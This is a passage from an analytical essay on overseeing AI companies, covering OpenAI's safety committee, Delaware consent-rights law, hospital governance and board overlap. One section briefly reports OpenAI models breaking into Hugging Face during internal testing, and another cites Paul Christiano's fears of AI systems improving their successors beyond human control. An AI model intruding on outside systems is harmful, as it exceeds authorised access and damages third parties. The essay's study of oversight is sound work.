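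The managers may have stopped the model on their own judgment, or they may have expected the SSC to refuse it and decided not to ask. In the second case, the approval right worked without anyone using it, much as defenders of appointment power hope the threat of dismissal will work. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right.

The cancellation offers some evidence of how much damage a refusal does. It came just before OpenAI's annual developer event, and Jackson reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, but nothing like the staff revolt of November 2023 followed. This supports the guess that holding back a model does far less damage than removing the people in charge, but only weakly, because OpenAI's own managers made this decision and explained it. Engineers might be less patient with a refusal from a committee of part-time directors.

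### Models that only the staff use

A company can do harm with a model it never releases. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while the company was testing them internally. One of the models that played a key role was unreleased, and OpenAI has since deactivated it, according to Fortune (2026). A right to refuse releases would not have covered those tests.

OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General only partly covers this case. Paragraph 9 gives the SSC oversight of "model development and deployment", which should include training and internal use, but the strongest measure named in paragraph 11 is halting a release. The company's lawyers could argue that stopping a training run goes further than halting a release and is therefore outside the committee's power. The committee's lawyers could reply that oversight of "development" would mean little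 if the SSC could not act on it, and that pausing one internal use is often a milder step than blocking a product. The SSC's argument seems better, but its position would be much stronger if the agreement explicitly listed internal use.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation that the company built for Astra and similar models. Staff cannot use a model until it passes. In August OpenAI also paused many training and testing jobs until they met its new security requirements, and on 28 August it restarted its largest training run. OpenAI's managers could have submitted both the evaluation results and the restart to the SSC for approval, but it is not public whether they did.

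This gap will matter more if Christiano is right to fear that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves and improve their successors so quickly that people lose control of them. He puts the overall risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at about 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but warns that these numbers express his beliefs and do not come from a precise model. Such a process could run mostly inside a company, so the most important decision might be made months before managers asked for permission to sell anything.

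### Staged releases and new products

Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that OpenAI would release Astra broadly with restrictions and give only a limited group of testers the model's full power. A staged release like this is often a sensible precaution, but it makes the question "did the committee approve the release?" hard to answer, because there are several releases.

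Suppose the SSC approves full access for 50 security firms. Six weeks later the managers extend it to 5,000 customers, with the same model and software. If the contract ties the committee's consent to the model, the managers need no further approval, although the risk has grown considerably. A better contract would tie consent to the conditions of access and require the managers to return to the committee whenever they remove a safeguard or exceed an agreed number of users.

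Staging also lets the committee correct its mistakes. OpenAI runs Astra on its own servers, so it can restrict access after release. The SSC can therefore approve a small first stage on limited evidence and use its power to require mitigations if problems appear. It could not rely on this approach for a model that customers download.

A company can also change the risk without changing the model. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's safety documentation for "dots", which OpenAI (2026) describes as always-on agents that run on the existing Astra model. An agent that works all day without supervision has more opportunities to do damage than a chatbot that waits for a question. The phrase "models or AI systems" in paragraph 11 is wide enough to cover dots, and putting an old model into a new product is a "deployment" under an ordinary reading of paragraph 9. But under the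 practice OpenAI described in 2024, managers brief the SSC on "major model releases", and they could decide in good faith that dots were not one. Since OpenAI thought dots needed their own safety appendix, it would be odd if the committee had no say in their release.

### The Deployment Safety Board

An approval right also fails if managers launch without asking, and OpenAI has had some experience with this problem. Before the SSC existed, OpenAI and Microsoft ran a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve either company's release of a model above a certain capability level. The board was shared by a developer and its largest investor, so it is not an exact precedent for a parent's veto, but its procedure was much the same.

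In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the safety board's review. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied his account and then confirmed it. *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, reports that around the time of the test, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three new features of GPT-4. When one of them, Helen Toner, asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one feature.

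GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023, led to a dispute over whether it needed a review. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, said in a deposition for Musk's suit that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth. Hagey's book identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

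Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further at the trial, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. He asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume this was true. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, Schizer replied that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was a paid witness for Musk's side, responding to an assumption Molo still had to prove, but his reasoning is sound. If a board punishes a skipped review only when something goes wrong, managers will skip reviews whenever they feel confident, and they will sometimes feel confident about a dangerous model.

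Murati's account also shows how easily a manager can defeat an approval right by passing on a false message. She says Altman told her what the lawyers had supposedly decided. A company can make this harder by requiring engineers to have written consent from the committee itself before they switch a model on, so that they don't have to rely on an executive's word.

### Whether a contract can bind the company's board

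Delaware law puts a corporation's board in charge of its business, so OpenAI Group's directors may not be able to promise by contract to obey a committee of another organisation. The problem was much smaller before October 2025, when OpenAI's for-profit arm was a limited liability company, because Delaware lets the owners of such a company divide its management almost however they like. The restructuring turned it into a corporation, which is subject to stricter rules.

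A Delaware judge had enforced those rules in February 2024, in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*. The defendant was the investment bank that later advised Delaware's Attorney General on OpenAI. Shortly before going public in 2014, the bank had signed an agreement requiring it to get written consent from its founder, Ken Moelis, for 18 kinds of action. These covered most of what a board does, including borrowing, issuing shares and appointing senior officers. A pension fund that owned shares in the bank sued.

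Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, applied a two-step test. He first asked whether the contract governed the company's internal affairs, unlike an ordinary commercial deal such as a loan. He then asked whether it took away, in a very substantial way, the directors' duty to use their own best judgment. He answered yes to both and struck down the consent rights. He also said the bank could have lawfully given its founder the same powers by putting them in its charter, for example as rights attached to a special share.

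Many companies had similar agreements with founders and investors, and Delaware's legislature acted within months. Section 122(18) of the General Corporation Law, in force since 1 August 2024, lets a corporation make such contracts with its current or prospective stockholders despite the general rule that the board manages the business. The corporation may agree to:

- refrain from actions that the contract specifies
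- obtain the consent of named "persons or bodies" before it takes specified actions
- promise that it, or other persons or bodies, will take specified actions

Dozens of law professors opposed the change, partly because it lets a board bargain away powers that shareholders expect it to keep. The new section did not apply to lawsuits already under way, so the Moelis case continued under the old law. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision because the pension fund had sued too late. It held that the consent rights were at most voidable rather than void from the start, so a court could set them aside only if someone challenged them in time. It did not decide whether Laster had been right about the board's powers.

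OpenAI's arrangement fits the new section well because the Foundation is a stockholder and the SSC is a "body" whose consent the company can agree to obtain. The SSC's power to require mitigations goes beyond a veto, but the section would support that too, because it lets a company promise to take specified actions. Anthropic could also use the section to give its trustees a contractual veto over releases without changing its charter, since its trust holds a share.

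In a section 122(18) contract, a court will not enforce a term that conflicts with the company's charter or that would be illegal in the charter. The company's directors also keep their fiduciary duties, and in a crisis they might conclude that the company should break the contract and pay damages. OpenAI's mission-only clause makes that harder, because the directors would have to believe that ignoring the SSC served the mission.

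The SSC's right would be safer in the charter, because OpenAI would have to file any amendment publicly in Delaware. The company and the Foundation can rewrite a private contract by agreement, and nine of the Foundation's eleven directors are also directors of the company. The two organisations must notify California of a change, which is a useful check but does not make the change public. A stock market listing might do so, because American securities rules generally require a listed company to file its material contracts, and an agreement that lets another organisation halt the company's main products would very likely count as material. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the SSC's contractual rights will survive a listing.

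## Powers divided between a parent and its hospitals

OpenAI's arrangement gives a committee of the parent a say over safety and leaves the budget to the company. In American nonprofit hospital systems, the parent usually controls the money and the corporate structure, while each hospital's own board oversees patient safety. Hospitals have divided powers this way for decades, and regulators, judges and researchers have examined the arrangement far more closely than anyone has examined OpenAI's.

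### What the parent reserves

As the hospital's sole member, the parent can elect its directors. The hospital's bylaws can also give the parent reserved powers, typically over the annual budget, large borrowings, changes to the bylaws and the choice of chief executive. The hospital's board typically keeps authority over the quality of care and the credentialing of doctors, which means deciding who may practise at the hospital and which procedures each may perform.

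A real list can be very short. *Virtual Mergers*, a training text from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, sets out what the parent of Northwestern Healthcare Network, a Chicago hospital group, could do:

- appoint and remove the members of its subsidiaries' boards
- approve amendments to their articles or bylaws
- approve or refuse a subsidiary's withdrawal from the system

None of these powers explicitly covers patients or budgets. The IRS nevertheless cited the group as an example of an actual merger, in which the parent had complete control of structure and finance, presumably because a parent that can replace a hospital's whole board rarely needs a separate right to approve its budget. The OpenAI Foundation's powers through its Class N shares are much like these, but the hospital parent's list includes nothing like the Foundation safety committee's right over releases.

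Separating control of the budget from responsibility for safety causes trouble when safety measures cost money. Suppose a hospital's board learns that its intensive care unit has too few nurses at night and wants to hire twelve more, but the parent refuses to raise the budget to pay for them. The board can close beds or keep asking, but it cannot hire the nurses, even though federal rules hold it accountable for giving patient safety adequate resources. At OpenAI, the safety authority sits with the parent instead. The SSC can hold back a model that needs more testing, but as far as the public documents show, the company's managers and board decide how many people and how much computing power go into the tests.

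Systems also differ in how much authority over doctors they leave to the hospital. Local control of quality is common, though a parent can take it back. St. Joseph's Hospital Health Center belongs to a national system, Trinity Health, but its *Medical Staff Bylaws* describe the doctors' functions as delegated by the hospital's own board. In Michigan, the parent's board itself adopted Henry Ford Health System's *Bylaws of the Medical Staff of Henry Ford Wyandotte Hospital* (2022).

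### Medicare's rules for hospital boards

To receive money from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, hospitals must meet a set of federal conditions. The Electronic Code of Federal Regulations' *§482.12 Condition of participation* (2021) requires every hospital to have an effective governing body that is legally responsible for the hospital's conduct. That body appoints the chief executive. It also appoints the doctors, after considering the recommendations of those already on the staff, and must ensure that they answer to it for the quality of care. It remains responsible for services that outside contractors provide.

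The rule on appointing the chief executive seems to conflict with the parent's usual reserved power. A hospital system can reconcile the two by having the hospital's board appoint the chief executive with the parent's consent, or by making the parent's board the hospital's governing body.

The second option dates from May 2012, when the government first allowed one board to govern several hospitals (Cook, DiVarco and Peregrine, *Revised Condition of Participation for Hospital Governance Permits Single Governing Body*). *Revised Guidance Related to New & Revised Hospital Governing Body* (2014), issued by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, lets a system's board govern each of its separately certified hospitals unless state law forbids it. The system may also set up regional boards. But inspectors still assess every hospital separately. A policy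 must name the hospitals it covers, and one that applies to "the system" is not acceptable. The system also may not run a single nursing service and move nurses between hospitals as needed.

A system board must also consult directly with the head of the medical staff at each hospital, and CMS expects this to happen at least twice a year. This gives the board a source of information besides the chief executive. If the system wants a single medical staff for several hospitals, a majority of the doctors who practise at any one of them can vote to keep a separate staff.

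Each hospital needs a programme that measures the quality of care, tracks medical errors and acts on what it finds. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 482.21* (2025) requires the board to specify how often the hospital collects the data and in what detail, so managers cannot decide this alone. In 2014 CMS still required a separate programme for each hospital, reasoning that a board that saw only system-wide results would struggle to spot a problem at one hospital.

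A system-wide average can hide a problem at one hospital. Suppose 2% of operations lead to a serious infection at each of five equally sized hospitals. If the rate at one doubles to 4%, the average rises only to 2.4%, which a busy board could easily take for chance. Since 2019 a system board has been able to run a single programme for all its hospitals, but each hospital must show that the programme takes account of its circumstances and deals with local problems. CMS revised its instructions to inspectors on these programmes in January 2026. A safety committee that oversees several AI models has the same reason to ask for separate results for each model.

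### Charities that shared a board with a business

In the 1990s, some nonprofit hospitals that were short of money put their buildings and operations into joint ventures with for-profit chains. The IRS had to decide whether such a charity still operated exclusively for charitable purposes, as its tax exemption required. Both the IRS and the courts looked mainly at who controlled the venture. Their decisions show in unusual detail how a charity can hold many formal powers and still lack control.

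The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 98-15* (1998) compares two hypothetical charities that own hospitals. Each contributes its hospital and all its other operating assets to a company it owns jointly with a for-profit hospital chain, and plans to spend its share of the profits on health grants.

| Feature of the venture | Charity keeps its exemption | Charity loses its exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Board seats | Three for the charity, two for the chain | Three each |
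| Stated duty | Community health overrides profit | No binding charitable duty |
| Daily management | An unrelated firm | A subsidiary of the chain |
| Renewal of the manager's contract | Both sides must agree | The manager decides alone |
| Top executives | The board chooses them | The charity agrees to two people who used to work for the chain |

The first charity has three of the five votes, so it can change the hospital's services or end the management contract. The second needs the agreement of at least one of the chain's directors to start a programme for a new health need. Its directors would also get most of their information from the two executives with ties to the chain. The IRS relied on all the facts together, so the ruling does not establish that a fourth vote alone would have preserved the second charity's tax exemption.

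In the successful venture, if community health conflicts with profit, the directors must serve community health "without regard to the consequences for maximizing profitability". This duty closely resembles OpenAI's mission-only clause. The IRS treated the duty as one part of control, along with the majority of votes and the power over the manager.

In *Redlands Surgical Services v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1999), the U.S. Tax Court ruled against a charity that had half the votes in a joint venture. The nonprofit parent of a California hospital had joined Surgical Care Affiliates (SCA), a for-profit chain, in 1990 to buy 61% of an existing outpatient surgery centre. Each side chose two of the four managing directors. The charity could show that it had repeatedly blocked proposals to expand the centre's range of procedures, but the court reasoned that stopping an expansion gave it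 no control over how the centre did its existing work. The charity could not make the centre offer a new service or change its prices. Nor could it dismiss the manager, an SCA affiliate that earned 6% of gross revenue under a contract lasting at least 15 years.

The partners had agreed to settle deadlocks by arbitration, which would have taken about a month, but the arbitrators had no duty to consider the charitable mission. A group of doctors decided medical questions, but the managing directors decided which questions were medical, and everyone in the group had a stake in the centre. A veto over safety can fail in the same way if the subsidiary's managers decide which questions count as safety questions, or if the people who hold the veto have a stake in the subsidiary.

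The charity was also supposed to supervise the quality of care under a separate agreement. That agreement ended after its first year, and the U.S. Tax Court found no evidence that anyone had negotiated the replacement it required. The charity's lawyers said they first learned of this around April 1998, about seven years later. The charity had almost no resources apart from its investment, and nothing in the record indicated that it could monitor the centre effectively.

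### What St. David's could do on paper

St. David's, a charity in Austin, Texas, had more powers than the Redlands charity. In 1996 it put all its hospitals into a partnership with HCA, a for-profit chain with 180 hospitals, and kept a 45.9% stake. It appointed half of the board, and no measure could pass unless a majority of its representatives voted for it. It could remove the chief executive without HCA's consent, and it could end the manager's contract if the manager endangered the charity's tax status. The partnership agreement also required the manager to meet a community benefit standard.

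A district court found these powers sufficient without a trial. The Fifth Circuit's *St. David's Health Care System v. United States of America* (2003) set that judgment aside because there was a real factual dispute about who was in control. The appeals judges went through the powers one at a time:

- **Votes on the board.** St. David's could veto a proposal but could not push one through, and the board dealt only with major decisions, so much of the hospitals' daily work never reached it.
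- **The community benefit standard.** St. David's could sue if the manager, an HCA subsidiary with a contract until 2050, ignored the standard. The judges doubted that it would go to court over every bad decision.
- **Removal of the chief executive.** The agreement required the chief executive to give the board an annual report on charity care. It seems that nobody prepared one until the IRS began its audit, and St. David's did not claim to have punished him.
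- **Dissolution.** St. David's could ask to end the partnership only after certain changes in the law, and neither partner could then compete in Austin for two years. HCA had hospitals elsewhere, but St. David's would in effect have ceased to exist.

The last item is an extreme case of the earlier calculation about removing directors. The charity would have lost almost everything it had by carrying out the threat, so HCA had little reason to believe it. The missing reports are more worrying, because St. David's could have removed the chief executive by itself and had much less to lose by doing so. It apparently did not use that power to enforce a rule about its own mission.

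St. David's eventually won at trial in March 2004, when a jury decided that it had kept its exemption, according to Mondaq's *Federal Jury Issues Taxpayer Favored Ruling in Whole Hospital Joint Venture*. The government preserved its right to appeal, but Mondaq's *IRS Preserves Right to Appeal St. David's Decision* questioned whether an appeal would be wise, because lawyers generally thought the Fifth Circuit's opinion already supported the IRS's approach. Half of the board seats plus several separate powers can therefore be enough to persuade a jury that a charity has kept its exemption. None of these decisions tested whether patients were safer when the charity had control.

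### Blocking and initiating

The joint-venture cases depend heavily on the difference between the power to block changes and the power to initiate them without the other side's agreement.

On a board of *N* directors that decides by simple majority, a group needs more than *N*/2 votes to initiate action and at least *N*/2 to block it. On a board of six, that means four votes to initiate and three to block, so a charity with three seats can only block. On a board of five, both take three votes, so a group can do both or neither. The three directors whom Anthropic's trust elects directly, on a planned board of seven, can do neither by themselves, which makes them weaker, on votes alone, than the charity that failed the IRS's test.

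The power to block is most useful when doing nothing is safe, as it usually is before a release. Once customers are using the model, doing nothing leaves any danger in place. The table shows what this means for a safety committee that can refuse consent but cannot order anything.

| Decision in dispute | If nobody agrees | Is a veto enough? |
|---|---|---|
| First release of a model | The model stays unreleased | Yes |
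| Access for many more customers | Access stays as it was | Yes, if the expansion needs consent |
| Withdrawal of a model in use | Customers keep using it | No |
| A six-week repair | Engineers do other work | No |
| A test by outside experts | No test takes place | No |
| Staff use of an unreleased model | The use continues | Only if it needs consent from the start |

A veto can sometimes have the same effect as an order. Suppose the company values a release at 10 and a repair costs it 4. If the committee refuses consent until the engineers make the repair, the company should agree, because it still gains 6. But the committee has this leverage only while the company wants something that requires its consent. If the flaw appears after the release, the company may need no further consent, and the committee would then have no way to use its veto to get the repair made.

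The SSC's right to require mitigations gives it some power to initiate action, which neither charity got from its votes. Someone must still carry out the order, so the committee would need to know who is responsible, when the work is due, and how to check the result. Otherwise, its instruction could end up like the charity care reports in Austin.

A later IRS ruling, *Rev. Rul. 2004-51* (2004), shows one way to divide control by subject. A university and a video company each own half of a venture that trains schoolteachers, and each appoints three directors. The university alone approves the curriculum, materials and instructors and sets the standard for passing. The video company chooses the locations and camera crews. The IRS accepted that the venture served the university's educational purpose, so the university's share of the income was not taxable as unrelated business income. But the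 venture was an insubstantial part of the university's activities, so the university's tax exemption was never in serious doubt. A hospital that puts everything it owns into a venture could not rely on the same result.

An AI developer could borrow this design. The parent would choose the evaluators, decide which tests a model must take and set the passing standard, while the company would keep control of prices, products and sales. The parent could then initiate decisions about safety without controlling the company's whole board. This boundary would be harder to enforce than the one between curriculum and filming, because decisions about price or access can also change how dangerous a model is.

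### Whether attentive boards run safer hospitals

Good legal powers do little if directors pay no attention to safety. Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein's *Hospital Governance and the Quality of Care* (2010) surveyed the board chairs of about 1,000 American nonprofit hospitals, and roughly 78% of those eligible replied. Fewer than half of the chairs named quality of care as one of their board's top two priorities, and only a minority said their board had received training in it. Boards of hospitals that scored high on standard measures of care were more likely to be active on quality than those of low-scoring hospitals.

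None of the chairs at the lowest-scoring hospitals rated their hospital as worse than a typical American hospital, and 58% rated it as better. These chairs had legal responsibility and access to their own hospital's results, but they were still wrong about how it compared with others. The survey cannot establish that board attention improves care, because a well-run hospital may attract more attentive directors. It also did not test whether a parent's board would have judged better.

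In *Hospital Board and Management Practices Are Strongly Related to Hospital Performance on Clinical Quality Metrics*, Thomas Tsai and colleagues (2015) combined surveys of boards and front-line managers in nationally representative groups of American and English hospitals. Hospitals with better management practices delivered better care, and hospitals with more highly rated boards had better management. Where boards paid more attention to clinical quality, managers monitored it more closely. This suggests a way for a board to influence safety without making clinical decisions itself, but a good chief executive could produce the same pattern by improving both the managers and the board's habits. Randomly assigning boards to hospitals would show which explanation is right, but such an experiment is unlikely.

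Few studies directly compare local boards with system boards. The nearest evidence comes from studies of hospitals that came under a new parent. *Changes in Quality of Care after Hospital Mergers and Acquisitions* (Nancy Beaulieu and colleagues, 2020) compared 246 acquired hospitals with 1,986 others before and after the deals. Patients' ratings of their experience fell modestly at the acquired hospitals, by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the others. Changes in death and readmission rates within 30 days did not differ significantly between the two groups. The acquired hospitals improved on measures of whether staff followed recommended practice, but the improvement had begun before the acquisitions.

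*The Anatomy of a Hospital System Merger* (Martin Gaynor and colleagues, 2021) examined one very large merger of two for-profit chains. The buyer moved its managers into the acquired hospitals and brought their electronic records into line with its own. Management practices became similar across the combined chain, but the study detected no gain in profits or in patients' health. A parent can evidently change how a subsidiary works without making it safer. Both studies measured a change of owner, which usually alters prices, staff and equipment as well as the board, so they are weak evidence about where a board should sit. They do count against assuming that a more powerful parent will improve safety by itself.

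### The collapse of AHERF

The Allegheny Health, Education and Research Foundation (AHERF) was a nonprofit system based in Pittsburgh with many boards. It grew quickly in the 1980s and 1990s by acquiring hospitals, medical schools and doctors' practices across Pennsylvania. In July 1998 it filed for bankruptcy with about $1.3 billion of debt, then the largest failure of a US nonprofit health care organisation.

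Lawton Burns and colleagues (2000) reconstructed the collapse in *The Fall of the House of AHERF*. The parent's board had around thirty members, and about ten boards shared oversight of the system. Few directors sat on more than one board, so most saw only part of the organisation, while the chief executive, Sherif Abdelhak, and his senior managers saw all of it. Many directors did not follow how money moved between the subsidiaries. Abdelhak later pleaded no contest to a charge of misusing charitable funds.

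More boards make a system safer only if they can discover problems independently. If three boards each have an independent 50% chance of noticing a problem, all three will miss it only 12.5% of the time. But if all three depend on a report from one executive who leaves the problem out, they will all miss it. AHERF was much closer to the second situation than a reader would have guessed from its organisation chart.

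The case cannot establish that layers of boards caused the failure, because AHERF also overpaid for loss-making hospitals and published misleading accounts, and other systems with several layers of boards survived the same years. The collapse was also financial, and directors may find a hospital's infection rate easier to follow than transfers among dozens of accounts. One remedy is to put the same people on several boards so that somebody sees the whole system, though this has drawbacks.

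### What carries over to AI companies

The lesson about blocking and initiating applies to an AI company with little change, because it concerns votes and what happens when nobody acts. The Redlands charity's experience with quality supervision also applies, since a parent that relies on a separate safety agreement needs someone whose job is to notice when it lapses. Medicare's requirement that the board speak directly with each hospital's senior doctor would be easy to copy. The parent's committee could meet the head of safety testing at least twice a year without the chief executive present.

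Hospitals get much better feedback on safety than AI companies do. A large hospital performs thousands of operations a year, and its board can compare infections and deaths with those at similar hospitals. Even with such figures available, the chairs in Jha and Epstein's survey misjudged their hospitals' performance. An AI company can count small failures, but the disasters that a safety committee most wants to prevent may never have happened before, so a clean record is weak evidence that they won't happen.

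Unlike AI engineers, doctors also hold licences that their hospital did not issue and cannot revoke, and they have professional duties that do not come from their employer. Federal rules give them a formal role in choosing their colleagues. A surgeon who refuses to perform an operation she considers unsafe can cite all of these. An engineer who objects to a release has mainly the protections of employment law and the option of leaving. Engineers can have great power when they threaten to leave together, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, but the staff used that power to bring back a chief executive, and no rule tied it to safety.

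A hospital's board also has outside oversight. State agencies or private accreditors inspect the hospital, and a serious failure can cost it Medicare's payments. But this oversight has weaknesses. Nine accreditors inspect more than 9,000 providers, and CMS worried that some providers had kept their accreditation after losing their place in Medicare, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS tightens oversight of accreditation facilities, limits fee-based consulting*. In June, CMS (2026) issued a rule restricting the paid consulting that accreditors may do for the facilities they inspect. The AHA, the hospitals' trade association, notes that state inspectors will accompany accreditors on some visits to check their work. The changes take effect in June 2027.

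A hospital parent can leave safety to the local board partly because licensed doctors and outside inspectors also monitor it. American AI developers face no comparable routine inspection as a condition of being paid, so a foundation that left safety to its AI company would rely much more heavily on the company's own managers.

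## Whether the same people should sit on both boards

Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee, whereas few AHERF directors sat on more than one board.

### Counting the overlap

The overlap between two boards can be measured as a percentage of either one. OpenAI's shared directors make up 82% of the Foundation's board but 100% of the company's, because every company director also sits on the Foundation's board. The first figure is more useful for judging oversight because it is the proportion of supervisors who are supervising themselves.

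Removing a company director takes six votes on the Foundation's board if everyone votes and a simple majority decides. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the two parent-only directors, would need four shared directors to join them. Four of the nine shared directors would have to leave the company's board to give parent-only directors a majority without enlarging the Foundation's board.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is more evenly balanced, with three directors who sit on both boards and two, Kolter and Christiano, who sit only on the parent's. The three could approve a release over the other two's objections, but Kolter and Christiano could block it by persuading one of the three. If one of the three gave up their company seat, parent-only directors would have a majority on the committee, so reducing the overlap would be much easier there than on the full board.

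Overlap is also different from a lack of independence, so taking shared directors off the company's board removes only one source of conflict. A parent-only director might own shares in a firm that sells chips to the company, or hope for a job at the company. Anthropic's trustees have no seats on its board, yet one left the trust to become an Anthropic executive. A shared director may have no ties to the company beyond her two board seats and no reason to favour it.

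### The case for shared directors

OpenAI says it shares directors because it wants the mission and commercial success to advance together and "to avoid fragmented governance". It has not argued for this at length, but there is a good argument for it.

Directors who sit on both boards know more about the company's models than directors who sit only on the parent's. A company director hears about a model many months before its release, when managers ask for money to train it. She sees which tests they dropped to save time and which executives disagreed. A parent-only director who first learns of the model from a summary a week before launch may not know what to ask. An observer's seat on the company's board narrows this gap, though an observer may lack a director's standing to demand answers.

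Shared directors can also act faster. In the earlier example of the chemistry model, a foundation with separate directors might have to replace the company's board and rely on the new members to read the tests before Friday's release. Shared directors who think the release is reckless can vote against it at the company's Thursday meeting. Nobody has to lose a seat, which avoids most of the difficulty of using appointment power.

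If the same people sit on both boards, the two organizations can also follow one strategy. The hospital board that wanted twelve more nurses could not hire them because its parent controlled the budget. With shared membership, the people who decide that a model needs six more weeks of testing can also fund it, and managers have less opportunity to give the two boards different accounts.

Directors who oversee both the parent and the subsidiary can still act against management. In 2023 a single board governed both OpenAI's nonprofit and its business, and four of its directors dismissed the chief executive. One of them, Adam D'Angelo, now sits on both boards and on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

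Most of these advantages do not require nine shared directors. One or two could carry knowledge from the company to the Foundation. Speed is the exception, because stopping a release at the company's board meeting takes a majority. The SSC's approval right makes that majority less important, since the committee can halt a release without winning a board vote.

When the OpenAI Foundation recently announced Christiano's appointment, it said its governance was stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Such people are useful partly because they fragment governance a little.

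### The critics' case

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argues that the right to appoint and remove company directors would be powerful if held by people loyal only to the mission. If the directors who sit on both boards are mainly loyal to the company, the right is close to meaningless, because they would be using it on themselves. The campaign worries that even conscientious, well-informed directors would find it hard to keep track of which organisation they were serving at any moment.

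Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen argued in 1983 that an organisation should separate the people who propose and carry out decisions from the people who approve them and check the results. Their argument supports limiting the overlap between the two boards. Someone who has helped to plan a product for a year has usually formed a view of it, and she may treat a worrying test result as a detail to fix after launch. She may do this even if she isn't thinking about money, so a rule about what directors may consider will not prevent it.

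The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) quotes Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation as saying that the foundation and the company are "tied together, not just at the hips but at the ankles". Bell compares OpenAI with California's nonprofit health insurers. When some of those insurers became for-profit companies in the 1990s, their charitable money went into new foundations, such as the California Endowment, whose boards were separate from the companies'.

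That precedent protects charitable money better than it protects safety. A foundation that has cut its ties to an insurer cannot tell the insurer how to treat patients. OpenAI's original restructuring plan would have had the same drawback. Directors who sit on the parent's board alone are useful for safety only if the parent keeps its powers over the company.

The advisory commission of nonprofit leaders that OpenAI convened in 2025 also asked for a clearer separation between the charitable mission and the commercial business, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The commission's advice was not binding.

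### Directors' other business interests

Some directors also have financial ties to firms that deal with OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website that grades the company on its commitments to the state, lists several:

- **Cerebras.** About two months after the restructuring agreements, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with this chip maker. Sam Altman, D'Angelo and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, all held personal stakes in it.
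- **Helion Energy.** Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion in this fusion company, which has discussed selling power to OpenAI.
- **Sierra.** Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, runs this AI start-up, which is also an OpenAI "Frontier Partner".

Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) puts Altman's stakes in roughly nine firms that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion in total. It adds that he owns no shares in OpenAI itself and that his fortune is spread over some 400 other companies. *Not For Private Gain* (2026) reports that David Vélez and Robin Vince, the two directors who joined both boards in July, run companies that are large enough customers that OpenAI profiles them on its website.

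These ties don't prove that anyone has misjudged a release, and some may matter more than others. A bank that buys OpenAI's products may prefer a reliable model to an early one, so Vélez and Vince could have commercial reasons to favour caution. A chip supplier gains when OpenAI trains and runs more models, and D'Angelo sits on the committee that can halt them.

The restructuring agreements largely let the company's own board judge which directors are independent, but they also require conflict-of-interest policies and three committees of independent directors, for audit and risk, pay, and nominations. A defender could reasonably add that people with enough experience to direct a company of this size nearly always have other business interests, and that they can stay out of decisions that affect those interests. Recusal works better for the Cerebras contract than for a decision to pause training,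 which could affect every supplier at once.

D'Angelo would still have a financial interest in Cerebras if he sat only on the Foundation's board. A foundation that wants supervisors without conflicts of interest has to check their investments as well as their board seats.

### What the law expects of a director on two boards

The leading Delaware case is *Weinberger v. UOP*, which the state's Supreme Court decided in 1983. Signal, a conglomerate, owned 50.5% of an industrial company called UOP and wanted to buy the rest. Two men who sat on both boards, Charles Arledge and Andrew Chitiea, used UOP's information to prepare a study, which concluded that any price up to $24 a share would be a good investment for Signal. Signal's senior directors saw the study, but UOP's outside directors did not. UOP's board accepted $21, and the $3 difference was worth more than $17 million to the minority shareholders.

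The court held that a person on two boards owes full loyalty to each company. Signal therefore had to show that both the price and the process of reaching the deal were entirely fair, and it could not. In a footnote, the court said the result might have been entirely different if UOP had let a committee of its outside directors negotiate with Signal.

*Weinberger* does not forbid shared directors. The Delaware Court of Chancery explained in *In re Trados* (2013) that a person who owes duties to two groups has a conflict only when their interests diverge.

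The mission-only clause gives OpenAI its best legal argument because it aligns a shared director's two duties on the decisions where a conflict would be most dangerous. According to Not For Private Gain, the agreements also count everything SSC members do in that role as a safety and security issue. When Paul Nakasone, another shared director, votes on a release in the SSC and again on the company's board, he has a legal duty to apply the same standard both times.

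The duties diverge again outside that area. Suppose the company can spend $500 million of computing power either on safety research or on a new video product. If this counts as a budget decision, a company director may weigh the shareholders' returns but a Foundation director may not, and someone on both boards has to act as both. Lobbying against a safety law raises the same problem, and Not For Private Gain criticizes the mission-only clause for not explicitly covering such lobbying.

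A director with a conflict usually withdraws from the decision, but OpenAI has too few other directors to decide without them. If all nine shared directors withdrew from a vote at the Foundation, only two would remain, well short of the usual quorum of half the board, and at the company nobody would remain. The footnote in *Weinberger* suggests a better answer. The Foundation could authorise Kolter and Christiano in advance to decide any matter on which its interests and the company's diverge, including whether something counts as a safety matter.

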